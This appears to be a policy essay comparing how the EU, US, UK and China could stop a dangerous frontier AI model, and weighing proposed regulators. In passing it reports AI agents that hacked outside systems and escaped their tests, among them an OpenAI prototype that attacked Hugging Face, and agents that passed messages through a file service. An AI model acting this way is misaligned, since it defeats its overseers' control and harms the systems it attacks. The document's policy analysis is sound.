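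The European Commission's AI Office is independent of developers, who do not choose, pay or dismiss its staff, but it is much less independent of politics. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. An official who recommends a large fine for an American developer is therefore asking the commissioners to risk tariffs on European cars. A separate agency could more easily ignore that risk.

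The arrangement does have advantages. The Commission has long experience of investigating large companies, and a single enforcer avoids the uneven enforcement that EU privacy law gets from 27 national authorities. The Commission also answers to elected politicians. National governments nominate its members, and the European Parliament approves them and can dismiss them all with a two-thirds vote. Voters influence the Commission only indirectly, but they would have even less influence over an agency that nobody could dismiss.

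### The first four months of enforcement

On 31 July, two days before its powers took effect, the Commission announced 38 more staff for the AI Office, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). That was a large increase for a small team, but a study Christoph reported on in May recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

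The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risk got additional questions. He had found the office very cooperative until then. The office also opened a complaint tool and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

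The incidents of that summer were the office's first hard case. Officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies told the Commission about their agents' attacks before telling the public. The Commission convened its scientific panel on 9 October, and the office then sent both companies formal requests that month about their security measures, outside evaluations and monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this.

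It is unclear whether the Act covers these attacks, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the agents were taking part in tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. According to a Commission official in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but they start to apply if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. He said this had happened with Hugging Face.

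This reading is sensible, because a company should not be able to excuse a real break-in by calling it an experiment. The exemption would be even harder to claim for a model that was already on sale when it escaped. However, if the rules apply only after an escape, the Commission can punish a developer for a poorly contained test but cannot order it to contain the test properly beforehand. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested instead treating the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. That approach would cover conduct before an escape, but the companies would have more reason to fight it in court.

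By December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies but might wait until January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Proceedings in January would begin six months after the attack on Hugging Face.

A fine would take much longer. Christoph thinks the closest precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under that law in December 2023, within months of the main duties taking effect, and fined it €120 million two years later. At that pace, OpenAI would learn the result at the start of 2029. Christoph argues that early investigations still matter, because platforms that had treated the law as a formality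 took it more seriously once the Commission began asking questions.

### American substitutes for a statute

No American statute gives a federal agency the job of overseeing frontier AI. Representative Lori Trahan, quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, said, "No federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong." The states' disclosure laws make developers publish and report but do not let officials block a release. The federal government has had to rely on persuasion and on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

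On his first day in office in 2025, Trump removed what little oversight there was by cancelling President Biden's executive order on AI, which had asked developers to carry out safety evaluations and report on models with potential military uses (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). By May 2026 the administration was reconsidering, because the newest models were so good at hacking. That month the campaign group ARI suggested two existing powers the government could use (*Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models*, 2026). The government could use the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require developers to report on dangers relevant to national defence. It could also refuse to buy from any developer whose model had not passed an evaluation, although a developer with enough private customers could manage without government sales.

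The Trump administration chose voluntary review. Lawfare reports that Trump had already dropped one draft order amid worries that voluntary reviews would become a licensing system and help China take the lead. On 2 June he signed another, which told agencies to design a framework under which developers may let the government examine a frontier model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. A developer can therefore decline to take part, or take part and ignore the results.

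The government also has little capacity to test AI. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), Kornbluh, who campaigns for stricter rules, puts the federal testing centre's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. The centre was called CAISI until the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

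### The suspension of Anthropic's models

In the same month as the voluntary order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, citing risks to national security. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the department used export controls. These rules let it require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad, and they also treat showing such technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A developer with customers and engineers from dozens of countries cannot easily block only foreigners from using a model, so an export restriction can amount to a general ban.

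The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI, without a formal order, to limit the release of its next model. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations.

The June 2026 episode is the clearest case so far of a government stopping a frontier model that its developer wanted people to use. It shows that the United States has a means of doing so. But that means, export law, governs who receives a technology and has no test for whether a model is safe enough for Americans. An entirely domestic danger, such as a model that persuades teenagers to harm themselves, would give the department no obvious reason to act.

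### The accord and the FTC

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused on measures such as internal and external safety audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but courts will not enforce it. The accord does not rule out later regulation, though Trump encouraged the industry towards "self-policing".

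The Federal Trade Commission, which had already begun an inquiry into the industry, might still give the accord some legal force. The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. If Northlake falsely advertised that outside auditors had approved Heron, the FTC could treat this as deception. It is less certain that breaking a promise to the president would count, since customers may never have heard of the promise.

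The FTC can compel a company to hand over documents and answer questions, so an inquiry could give federal officials their best view of the industry. It can also ask a federal court to stop a practice while a case continues. To show that a release was unfair, it would have to convince the judge that the model was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh. The agency has used this power since the 1990s mainly against misleading claims, misuse of data and fraud. A case about catastrophic risk would be unusual, and a judge might hesitate to block a model over an injury that had not yet happened.

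### Presidential regulation

The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call government by this kind of order and pressure "presidential regulation". According to Ramzanali and Lenhart's summary, Meyer and Sitaraman criticise it as less transparent, accountable and stable than either statutes or ordinary agency rules.

The events of June illustrate each complaint. An agency making an ordinary rule publishes a draft, invites comments and gives reasons, and anyone the rule harms can challenge it in court. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from these requirements because it was thinking of spies and weapons. A hospital that wanted Anthropic's models to stay suspended, or a business that depended on them, had no hearing where it could say so. And because informal talks ended the restrictions, the next developer has no published standard for what would lead to a suspension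 or what would lift it.

Officials can also use this kind of discretion to punish companies they dislike. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that federal approval of AI models would probably be used to punish companies that are out of political favour, and that the danger is particularly high for a product that people use to express themselves. Cato is criticising formal licensing, but its argument is stronger against informal pressure, because a licensing agency at least has to apply written criteria that a court can examine. Trump has also threatened companies that slow down, so a developer may not know whether caution or haste is more likely to get it into trouble.

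The strongest argument for presidential regulation is its speed, because a government that discovers a model capable of shutting down power stations cannot wait for a consultation to close. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic within the month, whereas the EU took until October to send formal questions about attacks in July. If Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, the first of its six-monthly evaluations might not have arrived until 2029.

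Presidential regulation also has a democratic defence, because voters choose the president but not the officials who write agency rules. Kornbluh adds that independent agencies already suffered from industry influence and slow procedure, and that the Supreme Court has now let the president dismiss the heads of most of them at will. If the president can dismiss the regulator, an agency's rules may also be a form of presidential regulation, with more procedure.

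Neither defence shows that acting quickly requires improvised powers. Kornbluh herself wants Congress to write specific duties and deadlines into law. Many safety statutes let an official act at once and justify the decision afterwards. American aviation law, for example, allows the regulator to ground an aircraft type immediately in an emergency, and its owners can then challenge the order in court. An election every four years is also a poor check on decisions that voters cannot see, which weakens the democratic defence. Presidential regulation is easiest to defend as a stopgap for an emergency that arrives before Congress has acted, and harder to defend as the normal method three years after Bengio and others told the Senate that a law was needed.

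### Britain and China

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the most capable government evaluators, but it depends on developers' consent and has no power to act on what it finds. It answers to a minister, and through the minister to Parliament.

Other British regulators can act on parts of the problem. The data-protection authority can order a company to stop using people's personal data, with as little as 24 hours' notice in urgent cases. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine online services that fail to deal with illegal content. Both make individual decisions independently of ministers and report to Parliament. Neither could act against a model solely because it was good at attacking hospitals.

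China's controls apply at an earlier stage. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China to offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. The agency can order corrections, suspend a service and have foreign services blocked. In practice this is a licence, and it covers much more than catastrophic risk. Much of the assessment concerns whether the service produces content the government forbids.

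The Cyberspace Administration is also the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. It is strong enough to control developers, but no elected body can dismiss its leaders, and a Chinese company is unlikely to defeat it in court. Of the four systems, China's has the firmest control over public release and is the least democratic. Western opponents of licensing have some reason to cite China's system, though the United States also licenses medicines and reactors without requiring people to have a licence to express opinions.

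### A week to stop Heron

Suppose an outside evaluator tells Northlake, a Californian company, that its AI model Heron can break into the networks of working hospitals. Northlake disagrees with the finding and still plans to release the model worldwide a week later. The evaluator sends its report to officials in Brussels, Washington and London.

The EU's AI Office could send Northlake a request for information that afternoon, but that would not stop the release. A full evaluation would take weeks, and an alert from the scientific panel could also come too late, since the office has two weeks to respond to one. The remaining option is the interim measure, which the Commission could lawfully order before Monday. EU law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before such an order, but it makes an exception for urgent cases.

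The Commission's lawyers would have to point to an apparent breach. The obvious one is that Northlake has not adequately reduced a systemic risk, and the evaluator's report would be their main evidence. Northlake would reply that the Act does not yet apply, because Heron is still in testing and not yet on the European market. The Commission could answer that a power to keep a model off the market would be of little use if it began only after launch. That is a good argument, but no court has considered it, and there is no public record of the Commission using the power. Northlake could ask the EU's courts to suspend the order. If the order stood, Heron would be on sale everywhere except Europe.

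The US Commerce Department could repeat what it did in June and restrict Heron within days. This would have the widest effect, because Northlake is American and could hardly launch a worldwide product without foreign customers. The department would need a national-security reason, and Heron's ability to shut down hospitals provides one. The FTC could ask a judge for a temporary order, which might also come in time, but the request would be less likely to succeed. Either step depends on whether the administration wants to act. No law requires any official to read the evaluator's report, and an administration determined to beat China might decide to allow Heron's release.

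In London, the AI Security Institute could check the finding if Northlake agreed to give it access, and the minister could ask Northlake for a delay. To order a delay, ministers would probably have to use the Civil Contingencies Act, which lets them make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare and existing law is not enough. The regulations lapse unless Parliament approves them within seven days. Even with approval, they last at most 30 days, after which ministers would have to make new ones. Ministers did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so they might prefer a new law. Parliament can pass one quickly, as it did in April 2025, when it took a single Saturday to pass an act to take control of British Steel's blast furnaces. Either way, the order would be hard to enforce against a company in California, and would at most keep Heron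 out of Britain.

| Power | Who decides | What they must show | Could it stop Heron by Monday? | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU interim measure | The Commission, subject to the EU's courts | Urgent risk of serious damage, and an apparent breach of the AI Act | Yes, but untested | The EU |
| EU evaluation, then required measures | The Commission, subject to the EU's courts | For risk-reduction measures, a serious concern that the evaluation has raised | No | The EU |
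| US export controls | The Commerce Department, under the president | A national-security reason | Yes, as in June 2026 | Foreign users, and in practice perhaps everyone |
| US consumer-protection law | A federal judge, if the FTC asks | A likely unfair or deceptive practice | Possibly | The United States |
| UK emergency regulations | Ministers, then Parliament within seven days | A threat of serious damage that existing law cannot meet | Possibly | The UK |
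| Chinese registration | The Cyberspace Administration | That the service is unregistered or breaks its rules | Yes, since Heron could not launch without registering | Mainland China |

Northlake could avoid most of these powers by keeping Heron for its own use, as OpenAI had done with the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. The EU's powers apply to models on the market, China's registration rules cover services for the public, and the FTC would find it hard to show that a product nobody could buy was unfair to consumers. Export controls could still deny Northlake's foreign engineers access to the model, but its American engineers could keep working with it.

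## Proposals for new regulators

American officials can currently stop a frontier model only by stretching laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. In 2026 politicians, companies and scholars proposed several kinds of new body to regulate these models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the heads of three leading developers, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, all want outsiders to test frontier models before release and a US-led body to have the power to limit access to the most dangerous ones.

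The proposals differ most in who bears the burden of proof. Under some, a developer would have to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Others would allow the release unless the government shows that the model is dangerous. Since nobody can yet measure these risks well, the burden of proof would often determine whether a model can be released.

### Approval before release

A medicines regulator puts the burden of proof on the company. To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must give the FDA substantial evidence that the drug works and show that it is safe for its intended use. The president appoints the agency's head with the Senate's consent and can dismiss them. Roughly half of the budget comes from taxpayers and the rest from company fees. If the FDA rejects a drug, the company can ask for a hearing and then go to court.

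Suppose Northlake asked a similar agency for permission to release Heron, its hypothetical model that broke into 12 of 40 test copies of hospital networks. If nobody could tell whether real hospitals were as easy to attack as the copies, Northlake would not have proved its case, and Heron would stay off the market.

Some recent proposals come close to this. According to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026), Amodei has suggested an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed federal safety standards for AI. Independent auditors would check that a developer met the standards before it released a model, MeriTalk reports.

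The main technical objection is that approval needs a reliable test. A drug trial compares patients who took a drug with those who did not, and the drug stays the same after the trial. Three former officials and policy researchers argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that frontier AI has no settled science of assessment. Models soon reach the top of any benchmark, and a certificate is of little use for a system that keeps changing. An agency that demanded proof of safety might therefore have to refuse every model or approve models on tests it knew were poor.

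Approval agencies also have a reason to be slow. An official who approves a harmful product may have to explain herself to Congress, but one who delays a useful product rarely does, because nobody can identify the people it would have saved. Deadlines reduce delays but may make approvals less reliable. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before its review deadline were more likely than others to run into safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed some of the data.

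OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes compulsory testing of the most capable models before release. The government's testing centre would evaluate each model and recommend precautions, but could not block its release. Developers would publish the findings and their response. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The paper also argues that no single company should decide the pace of AI, though under its plan a developer could still release a model against the centre's advice.

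Critics who want more control can object that approval comes too late to catch models like the unreleased prototype that attacked Hugging Face. To cover such models, the agency would need authority over training and internal use, which Bengio asked the Senate to grant.

### Supervision on the model of banking

Peter Wills, in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic should be supervised in a similar way to banks. Bank supervisors can examine a bank's records at any time and order it to stop an "unsafe or unsound" practice. The bank does not need permission for each loan it makes, and it can challenge such an order in court.

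Wills describes supervision as combining powers to gather information with wide discretion over how to respond. He would allow it only if no other form of regulation could achieve the goal, the goal mattered more than the risk of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal. He thinks frontier AI meets these conditions, although he accepts that supervisors sometimes work with limited accountability.

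The strange traffic between OpenAI's agents in May supports his argument. A supervisor who saw it could have ordered a pause, whereas legislators writing a rule would have had to foresee that agents might pass messages through a file service.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the evaluators Anthropic promised to embed would lack three things that bank supervisors have: pay that does not come from the company, a set process for escalating from questions to orders, and the power to act at the end of that process. They propose placing a supervisor inside each frontier developer, paid from a common fund. The supervisor could halt training runs above a stated size, the release of models above a stated level of capability, or the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. The developer could not dismiss the supervisor.

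A contract could create such a supervisor without waiting for Congress. There is a precedent in the New York clearing house, an association of banks that examined its members in the 19th century and could expel them. But Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a contract is weakest when it is most needed, because a developer facing an expensive halt to its work could withdraw or move the work abroad, so they want a law to follow. They also disclose that three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them some interest in the record-keeping they recommend.

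Supervisors with strong powers may not use them. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its lesser powers, but it did not use its strongest one before the bank collapsed in March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank failed the same month with 31 unresolved supervisory findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

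American bank examinations are confidential, so the public learned about those findings only afterwards, and voters could not have known that the supervisors were being too gentle. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that an AI supervisor should have to record its decisions not to act, and that someone else should review them. This would help, but the reviewers would need to see the same confidential material as the supervisor.

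Developers object to discretion for a different reason. Northlake could follow every published rule and still receive an order to stop, without knowing in advance what its supervisor would consider unsafe.

### Review by the National Security Agency

The American AI Security Act would give oversight of AI models to an existing agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to show the NSA their models before a first release and again after any substantial modification. The NSA would also see information about training, safety tests and release plans.

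The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether the model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or build a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it anyway if the government did not finish in time.

This last rule makes the agency's capacity very important. If the NSA can review four models at once and each review takes the full 60 days, it can finish about 24 reviews a year. If developers submit 36 models and major updates in a year, about 12 could go on sale without a completed review. A developer could also benefit from submitting models when the reviewers are busiest.

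Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations have neither the capacity nor the security clearances to replace the government. The NSA knows how hostile states attack networks and could compare Heron's methods with theirs, but it would be less useful against other dangers. The listed subjects do not include a model escaping its developer's control, which was the main worry after the Hugging Face attack.

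The public would also find it hard to hold the NSA accountable. Much of the agency's reasoning would be secret, so outsiders could not easily tell a sound recommendation from a political one. The president can dismiss its director, as Trump did with General Timothy Haugh in April 2025 without giving a public reason. Congress's intelligence committees could question the agency in private, but a hospital that wanted a model held back could not read the evidence behind the agency's recommendation.

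Giving a military agency power over AI companies carries a further danger. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin warns that people who already control the armed forces and intelligence services could most easily abuse control of these companies. He would rather leave more power with the states.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic proposed a much narrower power in a draft bill it had been showing to members of Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on about the scale that California's SB 53 counts as catastrophic (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its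 developer's controls.

Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers regularly. The developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. If an evaluator found an imminent risk of this kind, it would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to suspend the model. No other federal department or official could suspend it. In the version of the FRONTIER Act before the House, by contrast, the Secretary of Commerce could issue the order without asking a judge.

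Wiblin describes several further obstacles in the draft. The Secretary would have to personally sign off on a detailed explanation of how and when the model could cause a catastrophe. The government would have to prove that no less restrictive measure would work, and the judge would give no special weight to its expert opinion. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it.

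The word "imminent" could matter more than the number of deaths. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10 per cent chance that criminals will use Heron within two years to shut down hospitals across a country, killing 20,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 2,000, 40 times the bill's threshold. Northlake could still argue that a danger two years away is not imminent. Wiblin doubts that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction in the next year would clearly qualify.

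Anthropic had good reasons to fear a more powerful regulator. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its newest models in June. Federal judges have life tenure, so a president who disliked a company could not dismiss the judge hearing its case. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

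Other supporters of regulation were angrier. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Wiblin thinks the White House would keep its power to use export controls. But the Commerce Department runs those controls, and a developer could argue that Congress now expects the department to go to court instead.

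The bill would also override state laws on safety plans, outside evaluation and incident reports. Another clause referred to the states' power to halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It was not properly connected to the rest of the text, so it would have had no effect as written, but Wiblin suspects that Anthropic intended to remove that power. If the states lost it, nobody else could ask for a court order if the Secretary of Commerce did nothing. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general apply to the same court, which would keep the judge and the national standard without relying on a single official.

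Stanciuc (2026) reported on 20 October that Anthropic would revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash. According to Wiblin, the changes would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate off-switches, but he had seen no sign that states could order a developer to stop.

### A self-regulatory organisation

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Hassabis proposes that the AI industry fund its own watchdog, under government supervision. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI would sit on its board. Industry money would pay for skilled staff and for the computing power that large tests need.

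Under one proposal for a new regulator, any model that reached certain benchmark scores would count as a frontier model, whichever country it came from. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The regulator could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

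Altman called the plan "thoughtful" and Elon Musk called it a good starting point, according to the Los Angeles Times. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar body.

FINRA depends on government more than the term "self-regulatory" suggests. A 1938 statute provides for self-regulatory bodies of this kind, and a broker that deals with the public generally has to join FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can change them. A broker that FINRA punishes can appeal within the organisation, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. FINRA's board appoints its chief executive, but the SEC can remove officers who abuse their position or fail to enforce the rules.

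A voluntary version for AI would lack this backing. A broker that leaves FINRA has to give up most of its business, but a developer that left Hassabis's body could go on selling models. Its departure would also reduce the body's budget, by a fifth if five developers had been paying equal shares.

A coordinated slowdown might be illegal, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. In 1975 the US Supreme Court protected stock exchanges from an antitrust claim over their fixed commissions because the SEC had the power to supervise those commissions. AI companies would need comparable supervision or an exemption from Congress.

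Courts may limit what a private body can order. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA, a private regulator of US brokerages, from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. The ruling was preliminary, but it suggests a private AI regulator would need a public official ready to review an urgent order.

The evidence on FINRA's performance is mixed. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. They found that 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, and that about a third of these were repeat offenders. Around half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of those found another job in the industry within a year. Many offenders therefore stay in business under FINRA, though the study does not show whether a government agency would have done better. The study was possible only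 because FINRA publishes advisers' records.

FINRA also missed the fraud of Allen Stanford, who sold investors about $7 billion of false certificates of deposit. A committee that FINRA set up found that at least five sources had warned the organisation or its predecessor between 2003 and 2005. The SEC's examiners in Texas had suspected Stanford since 1997, but the agency did not sue him until 2009. Putting a public agency above an industry body therefore adds a second check only if the agency acts on what it knows.

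The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. FINRA tries to prevent this kind of bias by giving public members a majority on its board, but those members may gradually acquire interests in the industry. The article recommends that money from outside the industry pay for writing the safety standards, while companies pay for shared testing equipment. It also warns that a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies.

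### Meta's Oversight Board

A company can also create its own overseer, as Meta did in 2020 with the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. According to *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, published by Just Security and written by a founding member of the board, Meta must obey the board's rulings on particular cases but not its policy recommendations. Meta chose many of the first members, and the board now recruits new members itself.

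The board has changed some of Meta's decisions. It made the company restore a video in which the Taiwanese authorities warned about scams. In 2021 it ruled that Facebook should not have suspended Donald Trump indefinitely. As Tech Policy Press' *Taking Stock of Facebook vs Trump* explains, the board gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty, which left the final choice to Facebook. According to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*, Meta has carried out 75 per cent of the board's more than 300 recommendations. This is a respectable share, though small changes of wording count the same as major reforms.

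The board had much less influence on Meta's biggest decision. In January 2025 the company announced, without consulting the board, that it would end its fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on what users could post. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that a coalition of more than 250 campaigners and organisations then called on all the board's members to resign. In 2026 Meta considered abandoning the board before giving it another $13 million, enough to keep it running until at least 2028. Meta had committed $130 million when it set it up.

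The Oversight Board would like to work with AI companies, but none has publicly accepted. It recently tested ten AI models and found signs that they applied some countries' censorship laws to users in other countries. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* notes that the board has no formal way to influence the models' developers.

Several members of the Oversight Board have argued that AI companies need similar oversight. Nossel, in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, calls for outside oversight of the principles that Anthropic has written for its models. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* (Tech Policy Press), two of her colleagues object that the trust that appoints a majority of Anthropic's directors has a secret governing agreement, that its trustees serve only one-year terms, and that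 shareholders can override it. Board members have an interest in seeing their model spread, but anyone could check for these weaknesses if Anthropic published the agreement.

A board that hears appeals is poorly suited to catastrophic risk, because Northlake could not undo an attack on a hospital the way Meta can restore a video it wrongly removed. The founding member concedes that a body that acts only after harm would be too slow for AI, and recommends giving the board the power and money to look for dangers in advance.

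### Comparing the designs

| Design | Who appoints and pays | What triggers it | What someone has to show | Where to appeal | Who can dismiss the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency like the FDA | President and Senate appoint; taxpayers and companies pay | A request to release a model | The developer shows that it is safe enough | A hearing, then the courts | The president |
| Supervisor as in banking | Government usually appoints; a levy on companies can pay | Anything that worries the supervisor | The supervisor finds an unsafe practice | The courts | Government, sometimes only for misconduct |
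| American AI Security Act | President and Senate appoint the NSA's director; taxpayers pay | A release or substantial modification | The developer follows the NSA's recommendations | Probably a federal court | The president |
| Anthropic's draft bill | President and Senate appoint the Secretary of Commerce; developers may pay evaluators | An imminent risk above the thresholds | The government proves the risk to a judge | Higher federal courts | The president, but not the judge |
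| Hassabis's standards body | Appointments undecided; mostly industry pays | Benchmark scores | The developer passes the tests, once they are compulsory | Undecided; the SEC and courts for FINRA | Undecided; the board or SEC for FINRA |
| Board like Meta's | Members recruit members; the company pays | An appeal by a user or a referral by the company | The company's decision broke its rules or values | Nowhere | Trustees can remove members for misconduct |

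Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a test of whether anybody really has control. An adequate answer must identify who decides, state when the arrangement takes effect, and include a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. Someone must also have used the power to stop, or tested it in front of independent observers. A body that has done neither can still answer honestly by saying so.

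Anthropic's draft is the strongest at naming a responsible person, because the Secretary of Commerce has to approve each case. Hassabis's plan is the weakest at setting a date. He expects compulsory testing to follow quickly once the tests prove effective, but developers could argue for years about whether they have. The numbers in the bills, such as 30 days and $1 billion, specify the rules but don't measure how well anyone applies them. Meta's board can at least report how many of its recommendations the company carried out. It has also overturned decisions, whereas nobody has used or tested the stopping powers in any of the new AI proposals.

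The government's improvised action in June 2026 does surprisingly well on the same test. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, access to Anthropic's models stopped on 12 June and returned on 1 July, the day after the government lifted its restrictions. The department had a head who could answer for the decision, and the restrictions stopped access even though no published standard governed them. The test can show that someone is in control, but a dictator could also pass it, so it should be used alongside questions about whether officials give reasons for their decisions, whether those decisions can be appealed, and whether the officials can be dismissed.

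A new regulator could pass the last part of the test by holding a drill before its first emergency. It could order a developer to withdraw a harmless model for a day, while observers recorded how long the order took to reach the engineers and whether every copy stopped running.

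## Legislatures, courts and the danger of capture

A regulator that can take a model off the market needs other institutions that can overrule it, which in most democracies are the legislature and the courts. They have to make sure the regulator doesn't abuse its power over developers, or grow so close to them that it stops using that power.

### How a regulator answers for its decisions

A legislature controls a regulator first through the statute that creates it. In the United States, the wording of such statutes has mattered more since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. If Congress let an agency stop models that pose an "unreasonable risk" and left the phrase undefined, a judge could decide what it meant. Precise wording keeps the decision with elected politicians, but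 it may be out of date within a year.

Legislators can also control a regulator through its budget, sometimes by restricting its research. In 1996, after lobbying by the National Rifle Association, Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from spending its injury-prevention money on promoting gun control. It also moved $2.6 million, the amount the agency had been spending on firearms research, to other work. Federal research on gun deaths shrank for about two decades. A levy on developers, like New York's, makes it harder for legislators to cut an AI office's funding in this way, but also harder for them to discipline the office.

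Committees can question officials and companies at hearings, and a subpoena legally obliges someone to testify or hand over documents. In Congress the majority party usually controls subpoenas. Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that in August five senators wrote to the administration to ask about its policy on limiting access to advanced models. They were in the minority and could not compel an answer. Nine months earlier the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, Jim Jordan, had subpoenaed Sam Altman about OpenAI's dealings with foreign governments, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025). Jordan feared that European, British and Brazilian rules would restrict Americans' speech. Subpoenas can therefore serve opponents of AI regulation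 as well as its supporters.

Courts can check a regulator that is too lenient, if the regulator has to publish its reasons. In 1981 the Reagan administration dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court found in 1983 that the regulator had not justified the change and ordered it to reconsider.

But courts review an agency's actions much more readily than its inaction. If the regulator stops the hypothetical Heron, Northlake can sue immediately. If she never investigates Heron, a hospital usually cannot sue her, because since 1985 American courts have presumed that they should not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. An official who wants to stay out of court therefore has a reason to do nothing. Congress can correct this by giving the regulator mandatory duties and letting outsiders sue when she neglects them, as the Clean Air Act does.

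### Oversight of secrets

An AI regulator will have good reasons to keep some things secret, such as how a model helps someone make a weapon. The history of intelligence agencies shows how secrecy can weaken democratic control. In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that a secret court had let the NSA collect the phone records of millions of Americans under a law about records "relevant" to an investigation. Although the law was public, very few people knew how the court had interpreted it.

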